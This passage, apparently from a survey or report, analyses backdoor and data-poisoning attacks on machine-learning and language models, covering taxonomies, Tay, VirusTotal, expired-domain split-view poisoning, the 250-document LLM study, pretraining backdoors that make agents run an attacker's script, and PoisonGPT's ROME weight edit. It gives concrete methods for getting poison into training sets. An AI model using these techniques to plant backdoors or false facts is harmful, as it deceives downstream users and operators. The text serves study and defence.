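Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for an input x, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The sum on the left runs over clean examples with their correct labels y. The sum on the right runs over examples to which the attacker has added the trigger t, and it compares the model's outputs with the attacker's label y*. λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to the model's ordinary task.

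A malicious trainer can choose λ, but an outsider who only contributes data can't. The victim's training program weights every example equally, so the outsider's influence depends on how many doctored examples get into the training set. In the road-sign case, with 10,000 ordinary photographs and 100 doctored ones, the average loss on the doctored photographs counts one hundredth as much as the average loss on the ordinary ones.

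That can be enough, because the two sums hardly conflict. No ordinary photograph in the collection has a white square, so the model can learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at anything else. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, attributes backdoors to the "excessive learning ability" of models. A network with spare capacity will learn the extra rule along with the useful ones.

The formula also covers an attacker who never touches the data or the model. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which someone tampers with a shared software library that calculates the loss. When a victim trains a model with that library, the code automatically creates triggered examples and adds the right-hand sum.

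### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers measure an attacker's success with one number for each sum. Clean accuracy, which Gao and colleagues call clean data accuracy, is the proportion of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the proportion of test inputs with the trigger added that the model gives the attacker's label. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor.

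Suppose the company in the road-sign example tests its classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and the model labels 940 correctly, a clean accuracy of 94%. A clean model, trained without the doctored photographs, labels 945 correctly, or 94.5%, and nobody would worry about a gap of half a point. A researcher who knows about the white square then pastes it onto 200 photographs of stop signs, and the company's model labels 190 of them "speed limit", an attack success rate of 95%. If the clean model makes the same mistake on 4 of the 200, its rate is 2%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 190 errors.

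The choice of test photographs affects the attack's measured success rate. If the researcher had pasted the square onto all 1,000 test photographs, and 300 of those showed speed limit signs, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have scored 30% just by labeling those 300 correctly. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the attack on stop signs only.

The company can measure clean accuracy but not attack success rate, since that requires knowing the trigger.

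Attack success rate also assumes that the attacker wants one particular answer. When the trigger only makes a model less accurate, as with the Swedish signs, researchers report accuracy on triggered inputs instead. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) discusses jailbreak backdoors, in which a trigger gets a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. There is no single correct output to check for, so researchers have to decide which answers count as successes, and two papers with different criteria can report quite different rates for the same model.

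### How NIST classifies backdoor poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues place backdoor poisoning at the training stage, which for generative models includes both initial training and fine-tuning. They also place model poisoning there, which includes attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model". They also say that attackers alter a network's architecture during its training phase. In practice, NIST's training stage covers more or less everything that happens to a model before the victim deploys it, and an attacker can attack at this stage without training anything.

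An attacker's goal depends on the behavior that the backdoor triggers, and the stop sign is only the most familiar example. In predictive AI, backdoors count as integrity violations because they make the system produce wrong answers that suit the attacker. For generative AI, NIST's index also lists backdoor poisoning under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trigger phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, which fits their separate category of misuse. *BadReasoner* (2025) suggests that backdoors can also target availability. Its trigger makes a reasoning model think far longer than necessary, which ties up the victim's processors and raises their computing bill.

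The taxonomy is most informative on capabilities. It names six for attacks on predictive AI:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of testing data
- control of source code
- the ability to send the model queries
- a limit on control over labels, which applies when somebody else labels the data

Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. "Testing data" here means the inputs that the finished model receives, not the examples that a developer holds back to measure accuracy. The attacker must put the trigger into some training examples and later into an input for the attack to work. NIST classifies backdoors as training-time attacks even though the attack is complete only when someone uses the model. ATLAS has a separate entry, under AI Attack Staging, for putting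 the trigger into an input.

This requirement is a little too strict. Vassilev and colleagues themselves add that an attacker can control the source code instead, especially when the victim outsources training, and someone who controls the model's parameters need not supply any training data. But the attacker almost always needs some way to get the trigger into an input.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) concludes that, because the attacker needs both the training dataset and the inputs at inference, a defender does not have to start by retraining the model, which is expensive. A self-driving car could check its classifier's output against a second model or a lidar sensor, so that a wrong answer does less damage even if the backdoor remains.

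The last part of the classification is the attacker's knowledge, which varies between backdoor attacks. NIST uses the usual terms: white-box for an attacker who knows everything about the system, black-box for one who knows little or nothing, and gray-box for those in between. A malicious trainer has white-box knowledge, while someone who posts doctored photographs online may not know who will train on them.

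### Backdoors that arrive after training

Gao and colleagues sort backdoors by attack surface, the point at which the attacker gets in. They hold that an attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage of a model's development and use except testing, when the attacker wants the model to look normal. They describe six surfaces and roughly rate how often attacks through each one succeed.

| Attack surface | How the backdoor gets in | Attack success rate |
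|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | The attacker alters a library that the victim uses for training | High |
| Outsourcing | A hired trainer controls the data and the training | Very high |
| Pretrained | The victim builds on a doctored public model | Medium |
| Data collection | The victim gathers poisoned data and trains on it | Medium |
| Collaborative learning | One of many participants in shared training sends in doctored updates | High |
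| Post-deployment | The attacker alters a model that is already in use | Medium |

The two scenarios in *BadNets* are outsourcing and pretrained models. The road-sign company that collected doctored photographs is a case of data collection.

Post-deployment attacks do not fit the training-time label because they change the model after it has been trained. The attacker might break into a machine and alter the stored weights, or might use rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing a neighboring row. On a shared cloud server, an attacker's program could in principle change another customer's model this way. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which researchers found that flipping 84 of an image classifier's 88 million weight bits could backdoor it. The researchers worked out which bits to flip but did not carry out the rowhammer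 step. In another study, which searched for weights to alter in a face recognition system, the success rate was at most about 50%.

In 2020, Gao and colleagues found relatively few papers on post-deployment backdoors, but those papers were enough to show that "backdoors are training-time attacks" is a generalization about most of the literature rather than part of the definition. *Backdoor Learning* draws the same conclusion from attacks that use no poisoned data, which it takes as proof that backdoors can also be introduced at deployment.

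Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, instead split a system's life into five stages (pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference) and treat backdoor attacks and weight attacks as separate families. A backdoor made by flipping bits could reasonably go in either family.

### Recent surveys disagree about the definition

Several recent papers treat backdoors narrowly, as training-time attacks. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) covers only training-time attacks by someone with white-box access, though this is more a choice of scope than a claim about what backdoors are. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, goes further and states that backdoor attacks occur during the training phase. *Backdoors in RLVR* also calls them a training-time method,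 in which the attacker injects the backdoor during training and activates it during use.

The narrow definition is hard to apply consistently to language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks as manipulating training data, but includes one that involves no training, in which someone plants a few doctored documents in a database that a language model searches before answering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program on detecting backdoors, likewise counts BadChain as a backdoor attack, although it works through the prompt and needs no access to the model's training data or parameters.

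Other papers widen the definition on purpose. *BadTemplate* (2026) divides backdoors into training-time and test-time attacks and classes its own method, a doctored chat template, as a test-time attack. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) presents such templates as a way to get lasting control of a model without access to its training. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) includes tampering with compilers, the programs that convert a model into code for a particular chip. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) follows triggers through the planning, memory and tool-use stages of an AI agent's work.

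There is a good argument for widening the definition of a backdoor beyond training-time attacks, because to a user, a model with a doctored template behaves like one with doctored weights, working normally until a trigger appears. But the definition can become too wide to be useful. *BadTemplate* describes a test-time backdoor as malicious context that steers a model toward the attacker's chosen behavior, which would also describe a great deal of ordinary prompt injection. The definition could reasonably stop at components that come packaged with the model or that the system loads every time, because an attacker who alters them changes the product and not just one conversation.

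*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids some of this argument by separating injection, when the attacker plants the backdoor, from activation, when the attacker uses it. It applies this distinction whether the attacker has access to training data, to the model's parameters or only to its inputs. The distinction works well for the first two kinds of access. It is less useful for the third, because an attacker who has only the inputs can plant and use the backdoor in the same message.

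### Frameworks that connect backdoors to an attack chain

A few publications try to combine the research and security views. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) applies ATLAS to the phases of machine-learning operations, the routine work of building, deploying and maintaining models. It begins with the attacker's preparations and then assigns techniques to phases, so readers can see the attacker's goal and the phase together.

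*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares several security frameworks and rates ATLAS the most comprehensive on threats to models and their supply chain. It matches ATLAS techniques to backdoors planted through fine-tuning data, tampered copies of saved models, and poisoned adapters (small add-on sets of weights). But it lists both Backdoor ML Model and Manipulate AI Model, which are the old and new names of one ATLAS entry. Mappings like this go out of date quickly, so anyone using one should check it against the current catalog.

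The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "Backdoors and Trojans" as a sub-technique of Detection Evasion, under the objective of Supply Chain Compromise. This choice is defensible, since a backdoor's main advantage over cruder tampering is that tests miss it. ATLAS is also organized by the attacker's goal, but it places backdoors under Persistence and AI Attack Staging. A backdoor can serve all of these purposes, so the label depends on which one the editors had in mind.

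*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classifies attacks by their causal mechanism and records delivery, insertion, activation, capability, objective and impact as independent dimensions. It therefore treats the supply chain as a delivery channel rather than a type of attack. In the road-sign case, delivery would be the public dataset, insertion would be the company's own training, activation would be the white square, and impact would be a car that fails to stop. Recording these dimensions takes longer than assigning a single tactic or stage, but the analyst doesn't have to classify the whole attack by one of its parts.

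### What the training-time framing is for

Researchers group backdoors by stage and access mainly to compare results. Gao and colleagues recommend that every paper on an attack state its threat model, which is what the attacker can see and change. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that the word "poisoning" alone is not enough, because an attacker might poison training data, an agent's memory, a tool's description or even a benchmark.

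*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples and nothing else, so the number of examples is the main result. *BadReasoner* assumes an attacker who makes a language model's weights, uploads the model and then has no control over how the victim runs it. That attacker can use as many examples as they like, so a low count would matter little. A modest success rate from an attacker who can only add data may therefore be more worrying than a perfect one from an attacker who built the whole model.

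*Malice in Agentland* (2025) compares three attacks on AI agents under a single protocol. The attacker either poisons the fine-tuning data directly, supplies a model that is already backdoored, or tampers with the environment in which the victim records training examples. In one setting with direct poisoning, 40 doctored examples produced no successful attacks and 80 produced a success rate of about 1%, after which the rate climbed quickly. Because the experiments share a protocol, readers can attribute differences in the results to the attacker's position with more confidence than if the results came from three unrelated papers.

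The same assumptions determine which defenses are available. According to Gao and colleagues, inspecting the training data before use can help only against data-collection attacks, because in the other cases the defender never sees the doctored examples. Inspecting the model before deployment can't catch changes made afterward. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) excludes direct changes to weights for a similar reason. It detects backdoors by monitoring what agents do, and it says that detecting altered weights requires other methods, such as examining the model's internal activity.

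Researchers do not always keep the assumptions fixed. *SoK* defines white-box, gray-box and black-box threat models but follows none of them in its experiments, because each defense it tests has its own assumptions. It does assume throughout that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples. Gao and colleagues point out that in collaborative learning, where participants keep their data private, the defender may not have such a set. A defense that ranks well in such a comparison could therefore be unusable for some people who need it.

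The attacker's access also affects what researchers can prove about backdoors. An attacker might use cryptography to hide a trigger so that no practical amount of searching would recover it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that this does not arise when the attacker works only through labeled training examples. The model then has to learn to recognize the trigger from those examples, and a defender with comparable examples can efficiently learn anything the model can efficiently learn from them. The proof does not cover an attacker who chooses the model's function directly, for example by setting the weights by hand.

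## Training data poisoned from outside: Tay, VirusTotal and expired web domains

An attacker who works only through training data doesn't have to break into anything, because the victim collects the data. ATLAS has three case studies of this kind: Tay, a chatbot that learned from hostile users; VirusTotal, a malware library that somebody filled with junk; and a set of expired web domains that once hosted images for training datasets. Nobody in these cases entered the victim's network or planted a backdoor, so they are better evidence of how bad data gets in than of what a backdoor does afterward.

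### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that used its conversations as training data. Users of the message board 4chan organized to send it racist and abusive messages, and Tay began producing similar language in conversations with other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologized.

MITRE records the attack on Tay in four steps. Anyone could send Tay messages (AI Model Access), and Tay learned from them, so the attackers could influence its training data (Initial Access). They sent enough abuse to skew the data (Training Data Poisoning, under Persistence), and Tay repeated the abuse to users who had not prompted it (Impact).

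The Initial Access label fits Tay only loosely. It comes from the data branch of AI Supply Chain Compromise, and MITRE's *Data*, the D3FEND copy of that entry, lists open-source datasets and outside labeling services as the typical targets. Tay's attackers used the product as Microsoft offered it. Any foothold they gained was in the training data rather than in a computer.

Tay had no trigger. The closest thing was its "repeat after me" function, which made it repeat whatever a user told it to, but Microsoft built that function and everyone knew about it. MITRE treats the function as the attackers' means of getting abusive text into the data. Repeating an insult on command doesn't show that a model has learned anything. The better evidence of learning is that Tay later used abusive language unprompted, which was obvious to everyone within hours.

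The attackers had no special access to keep, so the Persistence label fits only the behavior Tay learned. MITRE notes in its current entry for Training Data Poisoning that such behavior may persist "after the poisoned data is no longer accessible", which is probably the best defense of the label. Even if Microsoft had blocked the accounts and deleted the messages, Tay would still have learned from them. The term "training-time" describes the mechanism correctly but wrongly suggests that the poisoning happened before launch. Tay was learning while it was in use, so a team that checked the training data only before launch would have found nothing wrong.

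Microsoft was well placed to detect this attack early. Every message passed through its own service before Tay learned from it, and a wave of similar abuse, much of it using one function, would have stood out in the logs. Screening new conversations before training Tay on them would have given the company time to react.

### VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files to see how various antivirus products classify them. Security vendors also use the uploaded files as data. In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had arrived through VirusTotal within a short time. They had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and the same compile time, which is the timestamp that records when a program was built.

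Someone had run one ransomware file through metame, a freely available tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many "mutant" variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors began classifying them as the original ransomware.

MITRE classifies obtaining metame as Resource Development, making the mutants as AI Attack Staging, uploading them as Initial Access, and the effect on the vendors' data as Persistence. The sequence has no Impact step. The attacker and the motive are unknown.

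This case had no trigger either, and it is weaker evidence of a poisoned model than Tay is. The case study records that vendors misclassified the mutants themselves, but a detector can misclassify a strange file even if nobody tampered with its training. A poisoned detector would also misclassify other files, for example by flagging harmless programs that resemble the mutants. MITRE says the vendors' models draw on this data, so that could well have happened, but the case study doesn't describe it.

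MITRE (2026) has added a filter to the ATLAS matrix that helps users separate mature threats from emerging ones. Training Data Poisoning appears under the filter's Realized techniques, but of the two incidents behind that rating, only Tay has a recorded effect on a model.

Persistence is a reasonable label here if it refers to the data. Mislabeled samples stay in a shared collection until somebody removes them, so a vendor who discards a bad model may train the next one on the same samples. Any access the attacker kept is much harder to identify. "Training-time" fits only if we assume that some vendor trained on the samples.

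McAfee's researchers spotted the attack from outside by noticing a sudden burst of near-identical files with a single compile time, but several vendors had already labeled the files by then. The attacker had also been careless. Someone who varied the timestamps and spread the uploads over a year would have been considerably harder to spot.

### Datasets that consist of links

A large image dataset for training can take up hundreds of terabytes. Hosting it is expensive, and redistributing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. Many maintainers therefore publish only a list of image web addresses with captions. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. To train on the dataset, people run a program that visits each address and saves whatever is there.

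The list stays the same after publication, but the images at those addresses may change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader see different things at the same address. They looked for lapsed domains. When a domain's holder stops paying to renew it, anybody can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions or add entries to the list.

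To find out how much of each dataset was hosted on domains that were for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it. Then they calculated how many images an attacker could control by buying domains, starting with those that cost least per image.

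| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
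| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

An attacker in 2023 could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Old datasets are generally easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but even new ones are vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

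An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset that links to it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten datasets in their original study and logged requests to them for a year. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on those domains, and when at least half of its requests to the domains were for those images. They report that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months.

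The researchers did not use the domains they had bought to poison any dataset. Their server answered each request for an image with a "not found" error, and each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. They tested the effect of an attack in two experiments, both of which used targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. In the first, they trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had altered only entries whose domains an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. With 1,000 doctored images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In the second, they made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mark a chosen picture as indecent, with a success rate above 90%.

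The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one whose images looked different, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. LAION-400M had about 180 million modified images, too many to check, so they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that the attack was not common by 2022, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

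### The same acts under different tactics

MITRE records the expired-domains study in six steps. It classifies downloading the list and buying the domains as Resource Development, creating the poisoned data as Persistence, and uploading that data to the domains as Resource Development again. The last two steps, damage to the dataset and damage to models trained on it, are both classified as Impact. MITRE (2024) reports adding two of the techniques that appear here, acquiring domains and eroding a dataset's integrity.

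The Persistence label is hard to justify for this step. The step comes between two preparatory steps, before any victim has downloaded anything, and MITRE describes it as something an adversary "could" do. Resource Development would fit much better, but the July 2026 change removed that option.

Setting the three cases side by side shows how much the labels vary.

| What happens | Tay | VirusTotal | Expired domains |
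|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes the bad data | No separate step | AI Attack Staging | Persistence |
| The attacker puts it where the victim collects data | Initial Access | Initial Access | Resource Development |
| The dataset goes bad | Persistence | Persistence | Impact |
| The model goes bad | Impact | Not recorded | Impact |

Some of this variation makes sense. Tay and the antivirus vendors already took in whatever people sent, so sending data was practically the same as getting it into the victim's system. Someone who buys a domain has to wait for a victim to download the images. The top row is harder to explain, because making mutant ransomware and making doctored images are the same kind of work.

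In the final step, MITRE also credits Carlini and colleagues with showing that an attacker needs to poison as little as 0.01% of the data. They took that figure from earlier attacks, and in their own experiment they poisoned one fortieth as much.

A separate attack in the same paper would fit the Persistence label better, because the poisoned text outlasts the attacker's access to the page, but the ATLAS case covers only the split-view attack. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They made no edits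 themselves, but estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. That estimate ignores bans and rate limits, which in practice would stop an attacker well short of that figure.

### What a downloader can check

Maintainers can protect a list of image links by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any image whose hash does not match the published one. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to add hashes and added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

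The hash check stops split-view poisoning completely but throws away a great deal of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were unchanged, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. A looser comparison that tolerated such changes would keep more images, but an attacker could craft a picture to pass it. Hashes also help only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but nearly all the popular download scripts ignored them. Three more link-based datasets, released after the paper first appeared, had no hashes.

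For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested saving the articles to each snapshot in random order, or delaying the snapshot's release to apply trusted editors' corrections first. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch 90% of the edits they eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

None of this helps with ordinary web pages. A hash can show that a page has changed since the maintainer saw it, but not whether it was already poisoned then.

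### Two hundred and fifty documents

Studies of poisoning used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large language model, that can mean hundreds of millions of words, which made such attacks seem unlikely. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the assumption that this amount grows with the training set, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training data per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.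 Including extra runs on more or less data, and three repeats of everything, they trained 72 models.

The backdoor was deliberately simple and designed to make a model write normally until it saw a fixed trigger string, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

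The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The models seem to have needed a certain number of examples of the trigger, more or less regardless of the rest of their training data, although the objective in the previous section would suggest that adding clean data dilutes an outsider's influence.

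Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They taught a partly trained model, Pythia, to switch from English to German at a trigger, varying the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the share. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

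The German backdoor weakened when the researchers continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How quickly it fell depended on how they had originally mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion from them. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

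Davies and Gal, who co-wrote the study, said in a summary that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this only for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Anthropic more carefully limited the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### Does the number hold for harder behavior?

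Later work mostly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not 250 as a general figure. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one four-billion-parameter model, with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, while their share of the data showed no consistent effect. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. An attacker who adds more poisoned examples also needs enough clean ones, because otherwise the model starts to misbehave without the trigger and the backdoor is no longer hidden.

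*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant a complicated policy in a leading model, because making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but newer experiments have come closer to showing that an attacker could do this.

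Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model, which had four billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, so in this experiment the larger models were more vulnerable.

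The dose was much larger than in the 2025 study. Here, 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the text in the 250 documents. The largest model still ran the command occasionally at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens. That is close to the earlier study's 420,000, but the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested worked much more often. Harder behavior probably needs more poison, though nobody has measured how much more across a range of model sizes.

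This trigger also weakens the rule in the research literature that a backdoor attacker needs some way to put the trigger into the model's input. At a company whose machines have such file paths, the victims' own requests would set off the backdoor. A rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

### Getting documents into a training set, and noticing them

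The 250-document study assumed that the documents were already in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how hard it would be to get them there by posting comments on web pages. By its estimate, only 0.13% of comments reach a training set, because sites reject them, crawlers miss the pages or later filters remove the text. At that rate, 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts, and the paper allows for between 100,000 and a million pages. The figure of 250 documents therefore understates the work involved, but an ordinary spammer with automated commenting software could still carry out the attack.

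ATLAS would classify such an attack the same way as the doctored road-sign photographs, with the poisoning itself under Persistence. For the gibberish backdoor, "training-time" is the most informative available label, because the result depends on how many poisoned documents the model is trained on and the attacker never has any access worth keeping. The agent backdoor's attacker, by contrast, can rewrite the script on the website at any time and so keeps a way to run new code on victims' machines, which is close to what Persistence means in an ordinary intrusion.

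Website owners might notice the flood of comments, but they have no reason to connect it with a language model. The developer has the poisoned documents but must find them among billions of others, and measuring the finished model's general quality is unlikely to help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows Cε^a, where ε is the share of corrupted text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. General damage therefore depends on the share of poisoned text, while a backdoor seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents, so an attacker with a few hundred documents in a huge training set can create a backdoor with almost no visible damage. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so applying their curve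 to 0.00016% is an extrapolation, but Hu and colleagues found much the same thing by testing models directly. At four billion parameters, their poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%.

Searching the text itself is more promising. Random gibberish is easy to filter out, but the agent backdoor's most effective documents were ordinary-looking prose that can't be identified by its format. One example is a software change note mentioning that a certain file path now runs a certain installation command. These documents must all contain the attacker's web address, however, because the model has to learn it. A developer would have a reasonable chance of finding them by searching the training set for download commands that point to the same obscure address in thousands of unrelated documents.

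## PoisonGPT: weights edited after training and republished

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in a finished language model and put the result online under a name one letter off the original's. They did this for Mithril Security, a company that was building a tool to certify where models come from. Searching the training data would not have exposed the change, because they never touched the data. ATLAS records this as case AML.CS0019, an exercise from July 2023.

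### One wrong answer about the moon

Huynh and Hardouin started with GPT-J-6B, a free model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. They imagined a school that downloads the model for a history chatbot. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the edited model names Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but never went to the moon. It answers other questions much as before.

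Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but no mention of the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people, to find out whether a routine check would catch the edit. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. A test about hate speech would miss a false fact about the moon however clumsy the edit was, so this result shows only that the edit did little damage elsewhere. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) has more relevant figures. Edits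 that inserted misinformation into Llama 3, a newer model, lowered its average score from 62.2% to 61.1% on one set of general-knowledge questions and from 33.0% to 31.9% on another. Someone screening uploads would probably have to ask about the altered fact itself to find the problem.

### How to rewrite one fact

The editing method was Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where language models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts and scrambled its internal representation of each subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect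 came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using two matrices.

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. When the model processes "first man who landed on the moon", the first matrix helps produce a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value v, which encodes what the model has learned about the subject. One matrix can store many such pairs, at least approximately.

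To change a fact, the editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for the key k\* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarizes the keys that normally occur, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, a key at right angles to k\* keeps its old value, and a key whose overlap with k\* is 0.1 gets a tenth of the change that k\* gets.

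To choose k\*, the editor puts about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit works in different contexts. To choose v\*, the editor searches for a value that makes the model output "Yuri Gagarin", with a penalty for changing the model's general representation of the subject. The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts only v\*, not the weights. The formula then changes one weight matrix, once. Huynh and Hardouin needed only a prompt, a subject and a new answer, with no training data.

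In 2,000 tests on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues' edits made the false answer more likely than the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the model preferred the true answer on 78.9% of prompts, down from 83.0% before editing. Huynh and Hardouin therefore exaggerate slightly when they say that other facts "remain the same". Edits also work in only one direction, so a model that names Gagarin as the first man on the moon may still describe Gagarin's own career correctly.

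### Seven steps, four tactics

MITRE records the exercise in this order:

| Step | What happens | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers download GPT-J-6B | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | Resource Development |
| 2 | They edit the moon fact with ROME | Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging |
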